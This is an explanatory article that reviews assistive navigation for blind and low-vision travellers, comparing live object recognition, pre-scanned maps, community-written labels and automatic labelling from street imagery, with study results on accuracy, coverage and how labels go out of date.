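The researchers found that an object detector alone kept changing its labels as the user moved. Their app therefore collects pictures of an object from several angles and sends them to a language model, along with the object's measured size and height. These measurements rule out some mistakes, such as labelling a 30-centimetre-wide object a coffee cup. Once the app chooses a label, it stores the object's position and can guide the user there even when the object is out of view. Within 0.75 metres of the object, the app switches from counting steps to guiding the user's hand.

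Twelve blind people searched for a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms of about 150 square metres each. They used Touvigation, Doubao (a Chinese AI assistant), or no assistance, and had up to four minutes for each search.

| | Found the cup | Average time, counting failures as 240 s | Average time, successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvigation | 48 of 48 | 78 s | 78 s |
| No assistance | 41 of 48 | 106 s | 83 s |
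| Doubao | 28 of 48 | 170 s | 120 s |

Touvigation was more reliable than unassisted search, but successful searches took a similar time with either. People without assistance received a rough hint, such as "on a table", which partly explains why they did better than people using Doubao. The unassisted searchers crossed the room quickly but sometimes passed close to the cup without finding it. Eight of Doubao's 20 failures and four of the seven unassisted failures ended with the wrong object.

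All the trials used the same target, so 48 successes do not show how often the app would name other objects correctly. If it mislabeled an object, it would guide the user accurately to the wrong one. The app also needs a phone with a laser sensor and a connection to online models, and its stored positions can drift. Its map covers only what the phone has already been pointed at, so it cannot replace a prior scan for someone who wants to know which corridor leads to the clinic.

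### A barrier that went up this morning

Scanning an environment in advance seems to avoid recognition errors altogether, because no model has to identify anything during the walk. People can check every name on the map before anyone uses it. The positioning system then works out which objects are near the user, and the app reads out their names.

A scan made in advance can prevent recognition errors for lasting features, as long as somebody checks the names and keeps them current. It cannot prevent errors for new objects, which are often the hazards a regular traveller does not expect. If workers put a barrier across the main path of a square this morning, an app that relied on the map alone would plan a route straight through it, even if the map was correct in every detail last night and the phone's position is accurate to the centimetre. For the user, the result is the same as a detector's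 miss. If the workers had taken away a bench, the app would announce something that was no longer there, which is a false detection.

NaviNote uses the live camera to judge which ground is walkable, so it may exclude the ground under the barrier and plan a way round. But this judgement is also a form of recognition, and is limited by light, distance and view like any other. If it fails, the user continues to hear a loud beep and the words "Correct direction" while walking towards the barrier. A cane will hit a barrier that reaches the ground, but may pass under a raised bar.

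The trials did not test obstacles that appeared after scanning. Yang and colleagues excluded routes with significant hazards such as construction materials, and Chen and colleagues did not report adding obstacles to the square after scanning it. The most relevant evidence comes from Guerreiro and colleagues, who warn that hearing about some obstacles may lead users to expect warnings about all of them, although NavCog could not announce objects that were moved or added later. When NavCog told users to turn at the end of a corridor, an open door there could also lead them into an office by mistake.

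More frequent scanning helps less than one might expect. If the barrier stands for five days and the operator scans the square every 30 days, the chance that a scan will record it is only one in six. If one does, the app may keep sending people round the barrier until the next scan, even after it has gone.

An old scan can still help a phone detect the barrier. If the map shows 10 metres of open ground and the depth sensor detects a surface 3 metres away, something has changed, and the app can warn the user without knowing what it is. People and parked bicycles would also set off such warnings, so the app would need a way to tell a lasting obstruction from a person about to move. Chen and colleagues suggest using automatic change detection to keep information about a place up to date, but NaviNote does not include this feature.

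A warning 3 metres from the barrier may prevent a collision, but the traveller can choose another entrance to the square only if someone has already come across the barrier and reported it.

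## Landmarks labelled by the community

A community label is a note about a feature or hazard that users or volunteers write and attach to a location. For example, a user might leave a label at the gate of a square to warn others about a new barrier.

Community labels record what people judged worth telling others, whereas recognition software reports what it finds in the camera's current picture and a scan records the shape of a place on one day. Labels can therefore cover things no camera shows, such as a change of texture underfoot or a gate that sticks.

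Some labels are borderline cases under this definition. A marker that a traveller saves for private use is a personal label, because nobody else can read or correct it. Some respondents to Saha and colleagues' survey about problems in the last few metres of a journey wanted such markers, for example for a particular park bench. A label that a volunteer writes from street photographs is a community label, but it can include only what the photographs show. A label that software generates from a photograph is a stored recognition result until a person checks it.

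A label can be wrong about what is there, where it is or whether it is still there. A note may describe a step accurately but be placed 10 metres from it on the map, or stay on the map for a year after builders remove the step.

### Clues to a bus stop

A small error in locating a bus stop can make a traveller miss the bus. According to *Field evaluation of a mobile app for assisting blind and visually impaired travelers* (2023), satellite positioning typically leaves a blind person about 10 metres from the stop, and a driver may not realise that they are waiting. Maps also contain errors, which a more accurate phone would not correct. Of 174 stops that the researchers surveyed around Boston, about 23% were more than two bus lengths from their mapped positions, or over 24 metres for 12-metre buses.

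Blind travellers can also reach the right pole and still miss the bus. Joanne Becker, a blind technology specialist at the Perkins School for the Blind, told CBS News that she would find a pole without realising it marked the stop, and the bus would go past (*MBTA, Perkins School Launch New App To Help Vision Impaired Find Bus Stops*).

Perkins released the iPhone app BlindWays in 2016 to close this gap. People add clues about lasting objects near a stop, such as a tree, a fire hydrant or a mailbox. Luiza Aguiar of Perkins writes that the clues guide users to within four to five feet (1.2 to 1.5 metres) of the stop, about the length of a cane, so that they can touch the signpost. Touching it lets them check the location without relying on the map or the clue. Rightpoint, the app's developer, reports 15,000 clues and 8,000 stops in *Perkins School for the Blind*, or about two clues per stop.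 These figures don't show how accurate the clues are.

In *Improving Public Transit Accessibility for Blind Riders* (2015), Hara, Azenkot and colleagues asked online workers to label landmarks at bus stops in Google Street View images. The 153 workers were 82.5% accurate across 150 stops, and simple quality control raised this to 87.3%, according to Makeability Lab's *Crowdsourcing Bus Stop Landmarks*.

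Campbell, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *Where's My Bus Stop?*, collected details about bus stops from people at the stops. Their system, StopInfo, was part of a bus-arrival app that over 100,000 people around Seattle used each week, often while waiting for a bus. It started with the transit agency's records and invited riders to confirm or add details. Each rider's report counted as one vote, as did the agency's record. StopInfo marked a detail as verified once it had at least three votes and 75% of them agreed.

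The researchers then inspected 38 stops. The table shows how often each source was right.

| Detail | Agency | Individual riders | Shown in the app | Verified details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side of the junction the stop is on | 97% | 78% | 97% | 9 of 9 |
| Number of shelters | 92% | 93% | 95% | 13 of 13 |
| Number of benches | – | 91% | 93% | 7 of 7 |
| Litter bin present | – | 79% | 75% | 6 of 6 |
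| Type of sign | 68% | 71% | 66% | 7 of 8 |
| Timetable holder present | 74% | 46% | 58% | 3 of 8 |
| Sign close to or far from the kerb | – | 57% | 55% | 2 of 2 |

Riders were good at counting benches and shelters, but they did little better than guessing when judging whether the sign was within a foot of the kerb. Field-study participants considered the sign's position one of the most important details, because it tells them where to reach for the pole.

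Voting cannot correct a misunderstanding that the voters share. When asked about a timetable holder, riders seem to have counted any timetable, including one built flat into the sign, but the researchers meant a protruding holder that a person could feel. The riders gave blind users the wrong answer even though they agreed with one another, so more votes would not have fixed the problem, though a clearer question might have.

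Six blind and low-vision people used StopInfo for five weeks and reported on 76 trips. They would not normally have attempted 29 of these by public transport, and they consulted StopInfo on 26 of the 29. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of those trips they took because of StopInfo. Participants' confidence and sense of safety did not change.

### Labelling pavements from photographs

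Project Sidewalk is a website where people explore streets in Google Street View and mark features of the pavement. *Project Sidewalk* (Saha, Saugstad and colleagues, 2019) describes the site's first 18 months, when 797 volunteers and paid workers placed 205,385 labels in Washington, DC. By the time *LabelAId* was published in 2024, the site had 757,730 labels across 15 cities.

To measure accuracy, the researchers carefully labelled 44 miles (71 kilometres) of streets themselves. They then scored users on whether those users had marked each kind of feature on each stretch of street. On average, users found 63% of the features, and 71% of their labels were correct.

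| Feature | Recall (share found) | Precision (share of labels that were right) |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb ramp | 86% | 95% |
| Missing kerb ramp | 69% | 21% |
| Obstacle | 40% | 48% |
| Surface problem | 27% | 73% |

Users labelled kerb ramps, the slopes that let wheelchairs reach the road, reliably but were poor at finding things a person might trip over. Some of the errors are differences of judgement, since even the researchers could not consistently agree on obstacles and surface problems.

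The researchers also hired five paid workers for each route to see whether combining their labels would help:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 68% | 69% |
| Keep every label from three workers | 87% | 60% |
| Keep labels that most of three workers placed | 62% | 81% |
| Keep every label from five workers | 92% | 55% |
| Keep labels that most of five workers placed | 60% | 87% |

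A majority vote removed false labels but also some true ones. The loss is likely to be worst for features that most people overlook. If each of three workers independently finds 40% of obstacles, a majority vote will keep only 35% of the obstacles, while accepting every label will keep 78%. For a hazard, it makes sense to keep a single person's warning and tell the user that nobody has confirmed it. For a label that could lead someone to step into the road, such as a crossing, a majority vote is safer.

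*Towards Mapping and Assessing Sidewalk Accessibility Across Sociocultural and Geographic Contexts* (2022) described the Washington labels as 92% accurate. In the 2019 paper, that figure is the recall of five workers' combined labels, nearly half of which were wrong.

Project Sidewalk was designed for people with mobility impairments, and its top severity rating means that a manual wheelchair cannot pass. Blind travellers need some of the same information for different reasons. For example, they can use a dropped kerb as a landmark. A sign at head height may leave room for a wheelchair but still injure a blind person using a cane.

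### Notes on a shared map

OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that anyone can edit. Soundscape, a Microsoft app, used such map data to call out nearby places as the user walked, with sound that seemed to come from each place's direction. It could also play a continuous sound that seemed to come from a chosen destination. The callouts gave little more than a name and a distance.

*FootNotes* (Gleason, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2018) added written notes to these places. A chime signalled that a place had notes, and the user pressed a button on a hand-held remote to hear them. The notes were functional ("Step hazard: the sidewalk drops off to the open pool"), visual, historical or social. Ten legally blind people walked a route in Kirkland, near Seattle. They ranked functional notes first and visual notes second, well ahead of the other two kinds.

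Even with the notes, eight of the ten wanted to know how to reach or enter a place. They knew they were near it but not where the door was. Gleason and colleagues suggest adding written directions for the final approach, which would make the notes more like BlindWays clues.

VoiceVista, an independent app built on Soundscape's open-source code, replaced Soundscape after Microsoft discontinued it. Comments on AppleVis' *VoiceVista* page describe problems that arise when an app reads out a map made for other purposes. One user found it disorientating to hear driveways announced as service roads, another complained of "crosswalk" spam, and a third noticed that somebody nearby was adding private homes to the map. The app's reliability also depends on its upkeep, and an update in October 2025 left several users with a blank screen for part of a day.

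### What NaviNote's users wanted to know

Chen and colleagues asked blind and low-vision people what they would write before building NaviNote. In workshops, 24 people placed recorded notes on tactile maps and then around a university campus, where researchers played the part of the app. Their ideas fell into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Safety | Steps, uneven paving, open water, hanging branches |
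| Accessibility | Lifts, ramps, reception desks, walls and kerbs to follow with a cane |
| Amenity | Bus stops, toilets, benches, opening times |
| Layout | The shape of an area, its exits, the edge of a cycle lane |
| Attraction | History, events, trees that serve as meeting points |
| Experience | Memories, and reviews of how accessible a place is |

Participants agreed that safety notes mattered most and should play automatically, because people cannot ask about a hazard they don't know exists. NaviNote therefore plays safety and accessibility notes when the user comes within 1.5 metres. For the other categories, it announces only that notes are nearby.

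Eighteen people then used the app in the London square, and all created notes by voice. Three used notes to ask questions. One of them was unsure who a statue depicted and asked other users to find out. The researchers added "Request" as a seventh category.

Eleven participants valued the safety and accessibility notes. Four singled out warnings about overhead obstacles such as branches, which a cane usually misses. Community labels suit a branch that stays in place for months, because one person can warn everyone who passes later.

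The warning has to come early enough for the user to stop, though. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 1.25 seconds, less time than many spoken warnings take. NaviNote also vibrates, and a user who stops within a second of the vibration will be at least 0.3 metres from the hazard. If the phone's position has drifted by 2 metres, the warning could come after the branch. The researchers had shortened the distance from 2 metres to 1.5 after a pilot study, to help people tell which object a note referred to. A longer distance for hazards alone would give users more time to stop while keeping other notes easy to match to their objects.

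The trial did not test whether a community could keep such notes accurate. The researchers had written 39 notes in advance, and each participant used the app in a separate session. No participant had to rely on a stranger's careless note or correct an outdated one. Gleason and colleagues also wrote the notes for FootNotes themselves.

### Places nobody has labelled

In StopInfo's first three months, 467 riders contributed details for 576 of its 8,481 bus stops, or just under 7%, mostly in busy areas. Coverage is also sparse on Wheelmap, a volunteer map of wheelchair access, where a review cited by Saha and colleagues found accessibility details for only 1.6% of places. A few volunteers also tend to contribute most of the data. Among Project Sidewalk's registered volunteers, the most active 10% placed 87% of the labels, so coverage could suffer badly if a handful of them left.

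Remote labelling helps because contributors don't have to live nearby, and paying them helps too. The researchers estimated that 100 paid workers could cover Washington in eight days for $34,000, with five people checking each street. *A Pilot Study of Sidewalk Equity in Seattle Using Crowdsourced Sidewalk Assessment Data* (2022) reports that volunteers and others had covered all but 5.6% of Seattle's pavements.

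If users find 40% of the obstacles on the streets they check, a checked street with no obstacle labels may still have several. When an app gives no warning on a street, its users can't tell whether two people checked it last week or nobody ever has. The app could tell them, for example with "no reports, last checked in May".

### When the bus stop moves

If three riders independently report which side of a junction a bus stop is on, and each is right 80% of the time, all three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two will be right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

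If the transit agency moves the stop across the junction a week later, the three reports will agree as well as before, but the correct ones will now be wrong. Voting reduces the mistakes people make when they look, but it cannot reveal a change that happened afterwards. In the StopInfo audit, the one wrong sign type among the verified details was for a sign the agency had replaced after riders reported on it.

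A voting rule can also slow down the correction. Under StopInfo's rule, an old position with three matching votes would stay verified after one rider reported the new position, since three votes out of four is exactly 75%. A second report would remove the verified mark, but the new position would need nine votes to reach 75% against the three old ones. Stops that received any submissions averaged about 1.5 in three months, so nine votes would take about a year and a half, even if every submission included the position.

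An app can avoid this by giving old votes less weight or dropping them, but this leaves fewer verified labels. If StopInfo counted only votes from the last three months, most stops would never reach three votes. Giving features different lifetimes would help, since a flight of steps can stay on the map for years, while a note about roadworks should expire within weeks. Gleason and colleagues proposed expiry dates for such notes but did not test them. An app also needs to know when someone made each observation. In the Seattle study, Project Sidewalk's labels had no date for either the label or the photograph.

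The photograph's date matters because a new label can describe an old scene. The photographs people labelled in Washington were 2.2 years old on average. Four of the 14 people interviewed about Project Sidewalk would still rather hear about a possible problem, even if it no longer existed. That is reasonable for hazards, since an outdated warning makes someone take a little extra care, but an outdated bus stop label can leave someone waiting where no bus will stop.

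### False and malicious notes

Chen and colleagues suggest three defences that social media companies already use: verified authors, votes for and against a note, and software that removes harmful content. But a new note about a hazard has no votes when it is most useful, and one person with three accounts can outvote an honest author. Automatic filters can also remove good notes, as one did in the NaviNote trial when it blocked a harmless note about a nearby mosque.

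Wrongly telling someone that the way is safe is more dangerous than giving a false warning, whether the information comes from a community note or a camera. Moderators with little time could therefore start by checking notes that a kerb is level or that a gate leads to the pavement and not the road. An app could also hold back such notes until a trusted person has confirmed them.

Users could also choose whose notes they hear. Gleason and colleagues suggest this mainly for opinions, such as a description of a sculpture, because it matters less who wrote a note if it states an accurate fact. But a blind user often cannot check a safety note in time, so it would be useful to know that a mobility instructor wrote it.

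### Too much to listen to

The notes in FootNotes averaged about 32 words. At 150 words a minute, a note of that length takes nearly 13 seconds to play, and a person who kept walking would cover 15 metres in that time. Participants stopped to listen, which is fine on a tour but not on a commute. Six said they would want historical notes only on a leisurely walk.

Filters are the obvious remedy, and participants in both the FootNotes and NaviNote studies asked for them. One FootNotes participant wanted to hide all art but keep the fountains. NaviNote lets users choose which categories play automatically, and four participants, all blind, switched attraction notes off. The app also skips any message it cannot play within 15 seconds, so that a walker does not hear about a place long after passing it.

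Any filter can hide something useful. For example, a filter that removes tourist attractions could hide a fountain that a blind commuter uses as a sound landmark. Two people in the trial suggested merging notes that repeat each other, such as descriptions of identical flower beds, which would cut speech without losing information.

### Who should write the labels

Sighted volunteers are the largest group and can work from photographs, so they can cover a wide area, but they do not always know what blind travellers need. Two-thirds of the wrong kerb-ramp labels on Project Sidewalk marked driveways, an understandable mistake for someone who has never needed to tell the two apart. One interviewee with a mobility impairment worried about reaching a place that a stranger had called accessible and finding that it was not.

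Chen and colleagues argue that blind and low-vision people should be authors as well as readers, because they know which details help. Actipedia's *Unveiling the Unseen* describes BlindWiki, where they already post sound recordings tied to places, about barriers, experiences and opinions. They seem willing to contribute, since nine of the ten FootNotes participants said they would write notes and seven would share them with other users. But a blind author can also miss things, such as a branch at head height that they happened not to hit. One FootNotes participant said, "I am never going to know enough to know what I am missing." Relying on blind authors alone would also give the people who most need the information the job of collecting it.

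Property owners and public bodies know about changes first, because they make them. A café can update its opening hours, and a transit agency knows when it will move a stop. Their records are still sometimes wrong or out of date. Seattle's transit agency had recorded the correct sign type at only 68% of the audited stops, and when Saha and colleagues wrote in 2019, Washington's official kerb-ramp data was nine years old. An owner may also not want to publicise a broken lift.

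Much of the disagreement disappears if different people supply different details. An agency can supply a stop's position, a waiting rider can confirm it, and a blind traveller can add that the pole stands beside a strip of gravel. Conflicts between reports are harder to settle. A recent report from someone at the location is usually better evidence of a physical fact than an older official record, but the people who have to use a route are the better judges of whether it is usable.

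### Automatic labels from street pictures

Software could fill gaps faster than any of these groups. In *RampNet*, O'Meara, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds kerb ramps in Street View. They started with lists of ramp coordinates from New York, Portland and Bend, Oregon. They calculated each ramp's direction from a nearby Street View camera, cut out that part of the picture and had a model mark the ramp's exact position. This produced about 850,000 labels, which they used to train a second model that can find ramps without a list of coordinates.

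The generated labels had 94.0% precision and 92.5% recall when checked against 1,000 panoramas that the researchers labelled by hand. The second model's average precision was 0.924. An earlier system from 2019 found 79% of ramps, but only 34% of its labels were right. The improvement is large enough to make automatic labelling of kerb ramps practical, at least in cities like the three in the test. Errors in the generated labels came mostly from ramps that were hard to tell from their surroundings (43% of a sample of 100) or partly hidden (27%).

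Kerb ramps are also the feature people label best. In *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rate wheelchair access from Street View. The ratings reflected visible features such as kerb ramps and crosswalks, but were much less informative about subtle surface faults, temporary obstructions and barriers visible from only some angles. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for preliminary screening, to decide which places people should inspect.

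*SceneScout* (2025) applies similar models to blind people's needs. It prompts the model to describe street images along a route, including landmarks that would help a cane user and the pavement's material and width. A model may guess at a material or a distant sign it cannot make out. If an app stores that guess as a label, every later traveller will hear it.

Human checkers can catch some of these errors, and software can help them. LabelAId estimates whether a volunteer's label is likely to be wrong, partly from its distance to other people's labels and to nearby infrastructure, and prompts the volunteer while they are still working. But a checker who looks at the same photograph as the model cannot feel the pavement or see what has changed since it was taken.

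*Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) also notes that companies update street imagery infrequently, and that photographing from the road misrepresents what pedestrians encounter. Even a more accurate model will put a bus stop in its old location if the image was taken before the stop moved. A rider standing at the new stop can correct the label in seconds, as long as the app doesn't require eight more people to confirm the change.
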